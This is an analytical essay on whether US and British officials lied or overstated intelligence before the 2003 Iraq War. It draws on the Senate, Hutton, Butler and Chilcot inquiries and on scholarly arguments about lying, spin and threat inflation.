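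Fred Hiatt, the editorial page editor of The Washington Post, reasonably argued in Bush's defense that politicians have to exercise judgment about Saddam's intentions. The American Conservative's *The Veracity of Bush* conceded this point, though it otherwise criticized Hiatt. The analysts themselves had admitted that Saddam's intentions were hard to gauge, and Bush had said only that Saddam "could" hand over a weapon. "Contradicted" is therefore a little too strong for that sentence taken alone. But Bush was using the danger as a reason to invade, and he left out the agencies' view that an invasion would make it worse, which was highly relevant to anyone deciding whether to support the war.

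The forecasts about postwar Iraq raise a similar problem. On 16 March 2003 Cheney said, "my belief is we will, in fact, be greeted as liberators", which was clearly a statement of opinion. He then made a claim about evidence, describing "the read we get" on the Iraqi people and saying there was "no question" that they wanted to be rid of Saddam and would welcome the Americans. Nearly a year earlier, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned of serious resistance from Baathists, jihadists and Arab nationalists. The senators acknowledged that they had not examined other sources of information officials had on this subject.

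### What the speakers knew

Comparing speeches with documents is a good way to detect overstated certainty, but it can't show whether a speaker never read the analysts' caveats, forgot them or left them out on purpose.

A senior committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that it was "inherently problematic to try to climb inside the heads" of policymakers. The senators checked officials' statements against the intelligence available to those officials, who may not have read all of it. To find out what each official had seen or been told, an investigator needs records such as briefing papers and meeting notes, or testimony from people who were there.

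In July 2003, for example, a reporter asked Rice whether Bush had known that some agencies disagreed about the tubes. Rice and other officials said that he had not known when he made his claims. The National Journal (2006) reported that he had been told that the Energy and State departments dissented. If that is right, Bush's silence about the disagreement is harder to excuse as ignorance, though the text of his speeches could not have shown what he knew.

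Selective declassification could also make officials' words a poor guide to what they knew. Rockefeller, the committee's chairman, complained that the administration could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. The committee's report raised this concern only briefly, but it is serious, because officials can make a statement that matches every public document while concealing a secret one that undermines it.

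### The vote and the accusations

The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5 on 1 April 2008, with support from all eight Democrats and the Republicans Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe. Hagel and Snowe endorsed the result but not the process. Members had filed 165 amendments. They settled or withdrew more than half but never got to vote on the rest, some of which Hagel and Snowe said they would probably have supported.

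Four of the other Republicans, led by the vice chairman, Christopher Bond, wrote a minority view. They complained that the majority had refused to examine statements by the Clinton administration and had not let the officials it criticized respond. They also reprinted statements by leading Democrats. Rockefeller himself had said in 2002 that there was "unmistakable evidence" that Saddam was working aggressively to develop nuclear weapons.

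Rockefeller answered that members of Congress did not see raw intelligence or the President's Daily Brief, and had received the October 2002 estimate only three days before the expected vote on the war. This is a fair reason to hold the president to a higher standard, though it hardly justifies a senator's use of the word "unmistakable". The Democrats' statements support the view that many people sincerely believed in the weapons. They don't rebut the charge that officials described the evidence unfairly, because the Democrats and the officials could both have exaggerated.

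The complaint about not hearing from officials is stronger. They might have pointed to briefings that the committee had missed, or explained their wording. An inquiry that does not hear from them can still find that a statement went beyond the documents, but it is poorly placed to say why. Rockefeller acknowledged this in his speech to the Senate, saying that where intelligence did not substantiate a statement, "the committee renders no judgment as to why."

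He was much less restrained about his own opinions. In the same speech he described a "manipulative attempt" to suggest that Iraq was involved in the September 11 attacks, and said officials "had a message they were driving and they stopped at nothing". He also said the administration had led the country to war "under false pretenses". These accusations about intent may be right, but they go beyond what the committee's comparison had established.

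Others went further than the committee. Nancy Pelosi's office wrote in *Senate Reports Confirm Administration Justification for Iraq War Built on Deception* (2008) that the administration "knew" its claim about al-Qaeda was unsupported. Lobe reported in *Senate Finds Pre-War Bush Claims Exaggerated, False* (2008) that claims about Iraq's WMD programmes were also generally unsupported, which is nearly the opposite of how the committee graded them.

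Hiatt erred in the other direction. In a column that The Spokesman-Review also published, he conceded that Cheney especially had sometimes spoken with too much certainty. To show how hard it was to find a lie by Bush, he then quoted several of the committee's favourable findings, but he cut off the nuclear finding mid-sentence. The blogger tehipitetom (2008), in *Beyond "Bush Lied"*, and the Center for American Progress both supplied the rest of the sentence, which described disagreements among the intelligence agencies. Hiatt was right that the committee had not shown Bush to be a liar, but it had not cleared him of lying either.

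The blogger concluded instead that critics should stop arguing about lies. He saw no useful moral distinction between wilful ignorance, self-deception and deliberate deceit, because the result was the same. That may be a sensible way to decide whether a president deserves to stay in office. It is less helpful for preventing a repetition, because clearer briefings might correct an honest misunderstanding but would do little to stop a deliberate lie.

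### Hutton and the 45-minute claim

The British argument centred on the claim in the government's dossier of 24 September 2002 that Iraq could have some of its chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. Blair repeated the claim in his foreword. In May 2003 the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan said that the government had probably known the claim was wrong before including it. His source was the weapons expert David Kelly, who killed himself that July after officials had confirmed his name to journalists.

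Lord Hutton, a senior judge, investigated Kelly's death and, unlike the American senators, directly addressed the question of deceit. In a chapter of his inquiry's report, *Issues relating to the preparation of the dossier of 24 September 2002*, he asked whether Blair, his communications chief Alastair Campbell or other Downing Street officials were responsible for intelligence that they "knew or suspected was incorrect or misleading". That wording is very close to Mearsheimer's definition of lying.

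In January 2004, Hutton found Gilligan's allegation unfounded, whether or not the report behind the claim later turned out to be wrong. Press Gazette's *Lord Hutton's key findings* (2004) quotes his reasoning that the report came from a source whom MI6 regarded as reliable. This is a sound test of whether the government believed the claim.

Hutton did find one sign of political influence. John Scarlett, who was in charge of the dossier, chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces the British government's main intelligence assessments. Hutton thought Blair's wish for a strong document might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues to use somewhat stronger wording than they would have in a normal assessment. This resembles the indirect politicization Pillar and Rovner describe. Hutton nevertheless accepted that Scarlett had tried to keep the dossier consistent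 with the intelligence.

The Hutton Inquiry's *There was no dishonourable or underhand or duplicitous strategy by the Government* (2004) takes its title from Hutton's most famous phrase. He was writing about whether the government had secretly leaked Kelly's name, not about the dossier, so the phrase has given a misleading idea of his verdict. Arms Control Today's *Questions Over Iraq Intel Continue to Plague Blair* applied it to the government's conduct in general.

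He also declined to judge whether the intelligence was strong enough to justify the government's view of the threat, because he considered that outside his terms of reference. The Independent complained that he had passed over the most misleading thing about the 45-minute claim. The original intelligence referred to battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not mention this, and newspapers ran headlines suggesting that Britain could be attacked. The government had been thinking about headlines. In the Commons debate on Hutton's findings, recorded in Hansard (2004), the Conservative MP Crispin Blunt cited an email about the dossier in which Blair's chief of staff asked what the *Evening Standard*'s headline would be on the day of publication.

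Blair told MPs in that debate that when they voted for war in March 2003, he had not known the claim was limited to battlefield weapons. His defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, said that he had known. Both men had backed the same dossier, so if they were judged only by comparing it with the intelligence, they would be judged the same. But if both accounts are true, Blair failed to ask an obvious question, while Hoon let the public go on believing something he knew was wrong.

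### Butler on the missing warnings

Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a committee that reported in July 2004. The committee compared the dossier with the JIC's classified assessments, much as the American senators later did with speeches. It found that the dossier's drafters had taken great care not to go beyond the JIC's judgments, but that the dossier omitted the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of them. The committee judged that the dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence, but not beyond them. It also said that Blair may have strengthened the false impression this left when he told the Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

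Butler's committee was more critical of the 45-minute claim than Hutton had been. It concluded that the JIC should not have put the claim in its own assessment or the dossier without stating what kind of weapon it was thought to mean. The omission had led people to suspect that the claim had been included because it was eye-catching. By the time the committee reported, MI6 also had doubts about the intelligence report behind the claim. But the committee thought the British statements about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were well founded, because they did not depend on the forged documents.

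Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion or culpable negligence in the way the JIC's assessments used the original intelligence. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Bush quoted a related passage, in which Butler's committee found no sign that policy concerns had pulled the JIC's judgments "in any particular direction". Both findings concern the JIC's own work, so neither clears Blair of overstating its judgments to Parliament.

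Butler was blunter in a House of Lords debate in February 2007, when he called Blair "disingenuous" about the strength of the evidence. He pointed out that in August 2002 the intelligence agencies had told Blair they knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons work since 1988. About a month later, Blair used the words "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Those dates are better evidence than a comparison with the dossier alone, because Blair himself had received the warning. They don't show whether he noticed the conflict.

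### Chilcot on Blair's belief

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry had much better evidence about what Blair knew, because it questioned him in public and read his private notes to Bush. In July 2016 Chilcot reported no evidence that anyone had improperly included intelligence in the dossier, or that Downing Street had improperly influenced its text. He mainly criticised the foreword, in which Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

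Chilcot concluded that the intelligence had not established this and that the JIC should have made that clear to Blair. His inquiry did not question Blair's belief in the threat. But it noted that the sentence in the foreword had been deliberately worded to rest on what Blair believed rather than on what the JIC had judged, which showed that the two were different.

Although Blair wrote "I believe", he was telling readers what the intelligence had proved, not just that he thought Saddam had the weapons, and they had no way to check. The JIC shares the blame, since its members saw the draft and could have objected. If they didn't, Blair had some reason to think the wording was acceptable.

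Blair replied that the report should put an end to accusations of lying and bad faith. When MPs questioned Chilcot that November, he largely agreed about the accusation of lying. He absolved Blair of a demonstrable decision to deceive Parliament or the public by stating things he knew to be false. But he said Blair had used his powers of persuasion when he should have put the issues and the evidence fairly before the country.

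In a BBC interview in July 2017, Chilcot said that a prime minister taking a country to war has to be "straight with the nation", and that he did not believe Blair had been. He also called Blair's account "emotionally truthful", meaning that Blair had relied more on belief and emotion than on the facts.

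## The case that officials lied

None of those inquiries accused anyone of setting out to deceive, but several scholars have. The more serious accusation is that officials lied about how good their evidence was, whether Iraq took part in the September 11 attacks, and whether they had already chosen war. The scholars do not need to show that Bush or Blair secretly knew Iraq had disarmed. That charge is weaker because, as a reader objected in the comments on Farrell's *Ignoble Lies* (2004), a president who knew there were no weapons would also have known that an invasion would reveal it.

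### Signs of an inflated threat

A cautious government will sometimes overestimate a danger. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Chaim Kaufmann (2004) proposed four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. Officials inflate a threat if they make claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, assert the worst case on one unrelated question after another, hold alarming intelligence to a lower standard than reassuring intelligence, or use circular reasoning.

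The second mark works because honest mistakes about unrelated questions should not all be in the same direction. If analysts are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, they will overestimate on all four of four unrelated questions only one time in sixteen.

Kaufmann thinks the Bush administration's claims had all four marks. Officials argued that Saddam would attack Americans at almost any risk to himself, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he was close to a nuclear weapon, and that he had chemical and biological weapons. They took the most alarming view both of whether he could be deterred and of whether his engineers could enrich uranium, though the two questions have little to do with each other. They also cited his hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

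The first mark is harder to apply, because people disagree about which experts are disinterested. Condoleezza Rice wrote in 2000 that any weapons Iraq acquired would be "unusable", since using them would bring "national obliteration". Two years later the Bush administration presented Saddam as a man threats could not restrain. But Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the government who had defended containment in 1999, had also come to believe this. His book persuaded many liberals to support the war.

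Kaufmann argued that none of the seven decisions by Saddam that Pollack had cited as reckless showed an unusual appetite for risk. Before Saddam invaded Kuwait, for instance, the American ambassador had told him that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute. Kaufmann has the stronger argument, but an official who considered Saddam reckless could still have pointed to Pollack as an expert who agreed.

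Kaufmann argues that officials already knew which policy they wanted and chose intelligence for its political usefulness, not its credibility. He quotes Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, who said in May 2003, "We settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on", meaning WMD. This is weaker evidence than Kaufmann suggests, because Wolfowitz was describing a choice among reasons for war, and people can choose the reason with the widest support while believing it. An unnamed official came closer to confessing when he told ABC News that the administration had not been lying and that it was "just a matter of emphasis", which is almost exactly what Mearsheimer means by spinning.

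The four marks also do not separate liars from people who have fooled themselves. The CIA's analysts judged the aluminium tubes by a double standard, but they appear to have been sincere. They were the main supporters of the idea that the tubes were for centrifuges, yet Kaufmann writes that they had rejected it, and he denies that the agencies' mistakes caused the administration's errors. His accusation is too broad for the weapons claims. It is stronger for the claims about al-Qaeda and Saddam's willingness to attack the United States, where officials contradicted what the agencies were telling them.

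### Mearsheimer's four accusations

Mearsheimer believes that leaders often lie for what they take to be the national interest, as Franklin Roosevelt did about a naval incident in 1941 to help bring the United States into the war against Hitler. He does not think that members of the Bush administration lied for personal gain. Under his definition, a liar must know or suspect that what he says or implies is false, and some of Mearsheimer's four accusations meet that test better than others.

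The first argument is that officials claimed to be completely certain that Iraq had WMD. On 26 August 2002 Cheney told veterans that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction". According to *False Pretenses* (2008), a report on the administration's statements, George Tenet later recalled that Cheney's claim went well beyond what the CIA was writing, and another CIA official remembered colleagues asking, "Where is he getting this stuff from?"

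Officials who spoke after the October 2002 estimate had a better excuse than Cheney, because the analysts' wording was firmer by then. Cheney could reply that he was only saying that he himself had no doubt. If so, he was honest about his own view but still gave his audience the wrong idea of the evidence.

The philosopher Thomas Carson (2008) answers this defence in *Liar Liar*. He argues that lying involves guaranteeing the truth of what one says, and that a liar need not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a car dealer guarantees a car's brakes an hour after his mechanic said she was unsure about them. He may sincerely think they are fine, but he knew he was in no position to guarantee them, and the buyer will rely on his guarantee and skip her own inspection.

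Carson, who developed his argument further in a 2010 book, thinks Bush and Cheney similarly gave strong guarantees that claims were true when they knew those claims were open to serious doubt. He considers their claims of certainty about the weapons particularly egregious. In some other cases, he thinks they clearly tried to deceive, but finds it unclear whether they lied.

Knowing that other people doubt a claim is different from thinking it false, so one can object to the word "lie" here. The dealer may think his mechanic worries too much, but then he should say that he himself trusts the brakes and let the buyer decide. Carson's argument depends on what each speaker knew. It plausibly applies to Cheney, who questioned CIA briefers closely and often and so had many chances to hear their doubts.

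The second accusation is that officials claimed to have foolproof evidence of a close alliance between Saddam and bin Laden. In September 2002 Donald Rumsfeld said he had "bulletproof evidence" of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. A link is a weaker claim than an alliance, and the agencies accepted that there had been contacts. But "bulletproof" suggests evidence that nobody could reasonably dispute. Rumsfeld almost certainly knew that the CIA disputed it, since his own department had set up a unit to find connections that the CIA had not found. Calling the evidence "bulletproof" probably meets Mearsheimer's definition, even if Rumsfeld believed in the link.

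Colin Powell's case is less clear. He told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq was harbouring Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a terrorist leader he called a collaborator of bin Laden. Kaufmann notes that Tenet told senators he could not describe Iraq's relationship with Zarqawi as one of control, and that Powell admitted in January 2004 that he had seen no "smoking-gun, concrete evidence" of a connection. Powell did not believe Iraq was linked to the September 11 attacks and had left that claim out of his speech, so he may have believed the claims he kept.

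Mearsheimer adds that two captured al-Qaeda leaders had told interrogators that bin Laden considered an alliance with Saddam but decided against it. The administration did not tell the public this before the war. Mearsheimer considers this concealment, not lying.

Mearsheimer's third accusation concerns what officials implied about the September 11 attacks, since his definition of lying includes deliberately implying something false. In a television interview, Cheney called the report of Mohamed Atta's meeting in Prague credible but unconfirmed. According to Kaufmann, the FBI and the CIA had been telling officials for months that the story was unfounded.

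Cheney knew the CIA's view because he had argued with the agency about it. Prados notes that he objected especially sharply to its rejection of the Prague story. These arguments are evidence that he misdescribed the state of the investigation, but they also suggest that he thought the CIA was wrong. If he suspected that Saddam had helped the hijackers, he was not implying something he knew to be false. Bush acknowledged a year later that there was no evidence of Iraqi involvement.

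The last accusation is that Bush and others claimed to be open to a peaceful outcome after they had decided on war. At a press conference on 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, Bush said he had not made up his mind about military action. Even if he sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons, that would not answer this accusation, because his statement was about his own plans.

It is hard to date Bush's decision to invade. According to New Statesman (2006), Dearlove told the July 2002 meeting recorded in the Downing Street memo that the mood in Washington suggested military action was inevitable. That mood doesn't show that Bush had already decided, and a government trying to frighten Saddam into giving way would also have prepared visibly for war. Bush's claim to be open to avoiding war might have been true in September 2002, but it is hard to believe by March 2003, since months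 of inspections that found no weapons had not led him to postpone the invasion.

Blair's government faces a similar accusation. In PolicyBristol's *The Double Deception and the Road to War in Iraq*, the political scientists Eric Herring and Piers Robinson argue that the government deceived the public by saying it wanted to disarm Iraq through the UN and was not seeking to remove Saddam. Leaked documents show that in March 2002 the government told the Americans it supported removing him by force.

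### The uranium claim

In the uranium case, investigators can trace a warning from the CIA to a particular person in the White House. The case began on 13 February 2002, when Cheney asked his CIA briefer about reports that Iraq was buying uranium in Niger. CIA analysts replied that the information came from a single foreign source and lacked crucial details. The agency then sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, who returned in March and said the story was unfounded. The CIA circulated a report of his findings but never gave it to Cheney. Tenet later called the report "unremarkable". Prados suspects that the CIA did not want to contradict Cheney, but whatever its reasons, its failure to give him the report helps his defence.

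That autumn, White House staff put the claim into a draft of the speech Bush was to give in Cincinnati on 7 October. The CIA asked them to remove it. Leading to War reproduces the CIA's objections, which were that the amount was in dispute, that Iraq might not be able to get uranium from that source, and that Iraq already had 550 metric tons of uranium oxide. The CIA also said it had told Congress that "the Brits have exaggerated this issue". The next draft still said that Iraq had "been caught attempting to purchase" uranium oxide in Africa. Tenet then called Stephen Hadley, Rice's deputy, and the White House took the sentence out.

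On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" of a recent attempt by Saddam to get large amounts of uranium in Africa. The CIA had accused the British of exaggerating this claim. Saying that someone "has learned" something implies that it is true, so Bush was endorsing the claim as well as reporting it. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that documents behind the story about uranium from Niger were forgeries.

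Rice at first blamed the CIA, saying on 11 July that it had "cleared the speech in its entirety" (White House, *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice*, 2003). According to the Sun Journal, she added that Tenet had never shared any misgivings with the White House. Eleven days later Hadley admitted that he had received two CIA memos and Tenet's call. Milbank and Pincus reported in *Bush Aides Disclose Warnings From CIA* (2003) that the memos expressed strong doubts about the claim. Hadley suggested that he had forgotten the details by January, and said, "I failed in that responsibility" (CBS News, *Bush Aide Takes Nuke Claim Blame*).

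Hadley's explanation is possible, since nearly four months separated the speeches. But someone who had forgotten the CIA's objections had several reminders of the subject. FindLaw's *The Bush Administration Owes the Public a Complete Accounting* notes that the State Department made the claim in a December fact sheet, and that Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and Rice all repeated it in January.

The CIA also gave officials reason to think its objections no longer mattered. Its senior officials told Congress about the uranium reports that autumn, and the agency let the claim into the fact sheet and objected only weakly to the sentence in the January speech. Leopold's *16 Words Were False* reported that State Department analysts had warned on 12 January that the Niger papers might be forgeries. It presented the warning as strong evidence that the administration had manipulated intelligence, but the analysts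 had sent it to the CIA, not the White House.

Rice offered another defence in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Downplay 'Mistake' in Bush's Speech*. She said the October passage had relied on one report about Niger, whereas the January sentence relied on several reports about three African countries. Yet the October draft had also referred to "sources in Africa", without naming Niger. Her argument is stronger if she meant only that new reports had arrived, and the Butler committee later judged the British claim well founded. But new reports would not explain why she said the CIA had never raised any doubts.

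Whether Rice herself knew about the doubts is still disputed. One of the two memos was also addressed to her. Hadley said he could not tell reporters that she had read it, but added, "Memo sent, we're on notice." In December 2008, Henry Waxman described further evidence to his House committee in *The President's Claim that Iraq Sought Uranium from Niger* (2008). The CIA's Jami Miscik had testified that she intervened with Rice in 2002 after Rice's aides resisted removing the claim from a speech, according to Scoop's *Gonzales, Rice Lied to Congress About Niger Intel*.

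That would show that Rice had heard the objection herself. But the committee's Republicans replied in *Chairman Waxman's Uranium Probe Ignored and Distorted Critical Evidence* (2008) that Miscik had also described a "very short phone call" with no discussion of the substance. So Rice may have known that the CIA wanted a sentence removed, but not why.

The record shows that the White House used a claim the CIA had told it in writing not to trust, and that Rice then gave the public a false account of those warnings. It does not show that Bush lied, because it doesn't show anyone telling him about the objections. Hadley knew about them, but he lied only if he still remembered them in January.

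### The tubes on television

In September 2002, Rice said on CNN that the aluminium tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear programmes, which contradicted the Energy Department's view that they were for rockets.

Rice had some support in the CIA's confident paper of 1 August. Rovner writes in his FPRI essay that the paper's reading of the tubes seems to have been a minority view among the agencies at the time, but a reader of the paper might not have realized that. In October 2004, however, Rice said she had known there was a dispute about the tubes, though not what it was about.

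That admission makes it hard to excuse her claim as ignorance or selective emphasis. She knew about the disagreement, and the word "only" ruled out the very use that the dissenters proposed. She may have believed the CIA was right, but she told viewers that the question was settled when she knew it was still disputed inside the government.

Bush was more careful in January 2003, when he called the tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". The statement was literally true, because every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but it was misleading because he did not mention that some experts thought Iraq wanted them for something else. If he already knew about the dissent, as the National Journal reported, the omission was concealment. The statement was a lie under Mearsheimer's definition only if Bush doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges.

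Powell showed the following week that an official could be more candid. He told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but argued that they were for centrifuges.

### What the British drafts reveal

A finished document may go further than the intelligence because its writers were careless, received a new report, or wanted a more frightening text. Drafts help distinguish these explanations because they show when each change was made, so a reader can check whether new intelligence had arrived. The emails sent with them sometimes give the writers' reasons. Herring and Robinson (2014) used such records in *Report X Marks the Spot* to study the British dossier of September 2002, and concluded that it deceived readers through omission and distortion.

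The dossier began in February 2002 as a paper on Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, complained that it did not quite show why Iraq was an exceptional threat. On 15 March John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, suggested covering Iraq alone. He wrote that one advantage was "obscuring the fact that in terms of WMD, Iraq is not that exceptional". Within days the government dropped the other three countries.

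Scarlett's note is the only evidence that he saw hiding the comparison with other countries as an advantage. Publishing a paper about one country is not wrong in itself, and a reader of the final dossier would have had no reason to find that focus suspicious. Leaving out the other countries to hide the comparison was clearly concealment, even if he believed Iraq had weapons.

The same day, another official, Tim Dowse of the Foreign Office, suggested stating how many warheads the chemicals could fill instead of their tonnage, so that the public would not notice that the estimated quantity had fallen. He admitted this would not "hoodwink a real expert". The dossier did not include his idea, so the suggestion is evidence of one official's attitude rather than of what the public was told.

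By September the drafters were openly worried about how persuasive the document would be. Desmond Bowen of the Cabinet Office advised Scarlett to weigh the value of caveats like "it is almost certain" against the use that opponents of action would make of them. Other messages set limits that support the government's account, if the drafters kept to them. One official asked for the document to be as strong as possible "within the bounds of the available ...", and Alastair Campbell wrote that nothing should appear unless Scarlett and MI6 were completely happy with it.

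Herring and Robinson's best evidence that they did not is the wording about whether Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons:

| Date in 2002 | Document or event | What it said, or what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Classified JIC assessment | Intelligence "indicates" that production is taking place |
| 10–11 September | Draft dossier | Some of Iraq's stocks are "probably from more recent production" |
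| 11–12 September | A new MI6 report arrives | Dearlove briefs Blair on it and says the source is unproven |
| 16 September | Draft dossier | Intelligence "allows us to judge" that Iraq "has continued to produce" agents |
| 28 October | Classified JIC assessment | Intelligence "indicates" production |

The new report, which Herring and Robinson call Report X, came from a source MI6 was still testing, who was passing on what someone else had told him. It seems to have been mostly a promise of evidence to come. One MI6 officer later said the man "promised the crock of gold at the end of the rainbow". The evidence never arrived, and MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003.

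Officials also used Report X to overrule their own experts. On 17 September, analysts in the Defence Intelligence Staff objected to the dossier's wording on production and on the 45-minute claim. Their deputy chief rejected the objections, saying that new intelligence supported the wording but was too sensitive for them to see. Campbell, the prime minister's communications chief, had already heard about that intelligence.

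The October assessment makes it hard to accept a defence Scarlett could offer, that judgments always involve some uncertainty and he was entitled to change his when Report X arrived. If the report justified firmer language, the JIC should have used that language in its secret assessments too, but only the public got the firmer version. The drafters also strengthened the claim about mobile biological laboratories that week, although they had received no new intelligence on the subject.

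Herring and Robinson accept that the officials may have sincerely expected the promised evidence. They write that the officials "gambled that deception would become vindication", which fairly describes misrepresenting evidence without disbelieving the conclusion. They are less convincing when they blame everyone who knew about Report X, because they cannot show who decided to change the wording. Dearlove told the Chilcot inquiry that he had forbidden any use of the report in the dossier, but Campbell told Hutton that Dearlove had allowed its use "through assertion".

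Herring and Robinson also stop short of calling Blair a liar. They think he may have lied in his foreword, or may have convinced himself that Report X would prove him right. In March 2002 he had written privately that Iraq's weapons problems "don't seem obviously worse than 3 years ago". Six months later he wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established continued production beyond doubt. When Chilcot's panel asked him to justify this, he cited a JIC assessment from March that used the words "it is clear". But the assessment said it was clear that Iraq was pursuing a policy of acquiring such weapons, not that it was making them.

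### Which accusations survive

One of the two remaining general defences is that officials were busy and had not read the caveats or had forgotten them. This may well be true of Bush and the uranium claim, and it could be true of Hadley. It does not help Scarlett, who wrote down what the dossier would obscure, or Rice, who knew that people disagreed about the tubes.

The other defence is that governments always argue for their policies. Corey Robin (2013), no defender of Bush, argued in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* that what Bush and his allies said was well within the normal range of talk about national security. Mearsheimer himself compares spinning to what lawyers do in court. He thinks people can protect themselves against it by asking questions, doing their own research or listening to the other side.

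Secret intelligence takes away most of those protections. The public could not read the assessments, and analysts who disagreed could not easily respond openly. Some British officials saw this as an opportunity. Daniel Pruce, who worked in Blair's communications office, wrote that the more they advertised that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, the better. A lawyer who did this would be asking the jury to trust evidence the other side could not examine.

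The accusation that officials knew Iraq had no weapons therefore fails, and nobody has proved that Bush lied about uranium or that Blair lied in his foreword. The accusation that some officials knowingly misdescribed their evidence still stands, and is strongest against Scarlett, for a paper designed to hide an inconvenient comparison, and against Rice and Rumsfeld, for claiming that disputed evidence was beyond dispute. Cheney's "no doubt" statement belongs with these if he had taken in the CIA's caveats, which seems likely but is unproven.

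## The case that officials believed what they said

The officials' best defence is that they were afraid. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they expected a worse attack and thought Saddam might supply the weapons for it. On this view, they exaggerated out of alarm rather than cynicism. The historian Melvyn Leffler makes the fullest case for this view in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023).

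### Leffler's interviews and his critics

Leffler interviewed more than twenty of Bush's officials, including Cheney, Rice, Powell, Hadley and Wolfowitz, but not Bush or Rumsfeld. *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews with a reply by Leffler, describes how he conducted the interviews. A former aide to Cheney arranged the access. Cheney's chief of staff, Scooter Libby, urged Leffler to forget everything he had read. Leffler worried that the officials might be better at spinning than he was at probing, so he checked their accounts against declassified American papers, British and UN documents, and captured Iraqi records.

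Leffler concluded that fear, power and hubris led to the war. Officials feared another attack and felt guilty about the last one. American military power, which had just toppled the Taliban in Afghanistan, made removing Saddam look easy. Out of hubris, officials didn't ask what an invasion would cost. Leffler thinks Bush was slower than his advisers to choose war and hoped until early 2003 that threats might make Saddam disarm or leave.

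According to Leffler, Bush "never doubted that the Iraqi dictator had WMD". Leffler thinks the daily and weekly intelligence reports influenced officials far more than the October 2002 estimate did. This supports the case that Bush was sincere, because the WMD Commission found that the daily articles had probably conveyed too much certainty.

Most of the reviewers objected to how much Leffler relied on what officials said years later. Richard Immerman, a historian, had declined to interview Wolfowitz for his own book ("How could I believe him?"). He thought Leffler's account was uncomfortably close to the history that policymakers want. Don Casler, a political scientist, pointed out that people who had started a war on false claims had strong reasons to say they had never been eager for it. He suggested that Leffler publish his interview questions or transcripts.

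Leffler replied that he had trusted the interviews where documents confirmed them. He cites seven documents from the time in which officials gave self-defence as their motive. He had made much the same argument about fear in articles of 2004 and 2005, before he had interviewed anyone, so the officials did not talk him into it. He may, however, have believed them more readily because they agreed with him.

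Stieb (2023), in *Confronting the Iraq War*, gives an example of how recollections can mislead. Wolfowitz said in 2010 that he had been worried about what Saddam might do in 2010, not what he would do in 2001. Yet he sounds much more alarmed in a memo he wrote the week after the September 11 attacks, in which he argued that "even a 10% chance" that Saddam was behind them would make eliminating the threat a top priority.

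Frank Costigliola, who introduced the reviews, suggested that the officials, even if they were honest with interviewers, may have been "spinning" the history for themselves. After the war went badly, they could have remembered a mixture of fear, ambition, excitement and desire for revenge as fear alone.

The evidence about Bush's diplomacy is also mixed. Leffler cites Blair's statement, also a recollection, that Bush agreed in the summer of 2002 to avoid war if Saddam complied with the inspectors. But Pfiffner (2018), in *President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq*, reports that when a senior State Department official warned Rice against the war in July 2002, she told him the president had made up his mind.

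These disputes are mostly about why officials wanted the war, not whether they believed in the weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a survey of the scholarship, divides scholars into those who think officials wanted security and those who think they wanted to preserve American dominance. Some in the second group call the weapons a pretext. But Daniel Luban, in a reply to Bush's defenders, notes that people can sincerely believe a claim and still use it as a pretext, if it is not their main reason for acting. Even Stieb accepts that all of Bush's advisers saw Saddam as some kind of threat.

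Stieb's more damaging complaint is that Leffler almost ignores how dishonestly officials used intelligence. Bush told the public, for instance, that Saddam had a "massive stockpile" of biological weapons, although the CIA had warned that it had no specific evidence about the programme's scope. Fear may explain why Bush believed in a large stockpile, but it does not explain why he left out the CIA's warning.

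### Silberman and Feith

Laurence Silberman, who led the WMD Commission with Charles Robb, defended Bush in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2015 after hearing a journalist say on television that Bush had "lied us into war". In the excerpt reprinted in History News Network's *The Dangerous Lie That 'Bush Lied'*, he wrote that the agencies had told Bush with 90 percent confidence that Saddam had WMD. Tenet had called the case "a slam dunk", the daily briefs had been even more alarmist than the estimate, and the commission had found no pressure on the agencies. *Trump* (Elder, 2016) also quotes his claim that nobody in Washington politics had seriously disagreed with the agencies before the invasion.

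This is good evidence that Bush believed Iraq had the weapons, but Silberman used it to answer a broader accusation. His commission had no authority to examine how officials used the intelligence. The agencies wrote "high confidence" rather than 90 percent in the declassified judgments of the October 2002 estimate. If the 90 percent figure is right, Cheney left out a one-in-ten chance of error when he said there was "no doubt". Tenet made his "slam dunk" remark in December 2002, so it cannot explain what officials said that summer and autumn.

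Silberman also wrote that Powell's UN speech relied entirely on WMD, but part of it was about al-Qaeda, the subject on which officials' statements departed furthest from the intelligence.

The journalist Bob Woodward, whom Elder also quotes, spent 18 months studying Bush's decision and found no lying. He reported that Bush himself was sceptical and told Tenet not to let anyone stretch the case on WMD. A president planning to deceive people would have had little reason to say this in private. But the remark also suggests that Bush knew the case could be stretched, and so had some reason to ask whether his colleagues were already stretching it.

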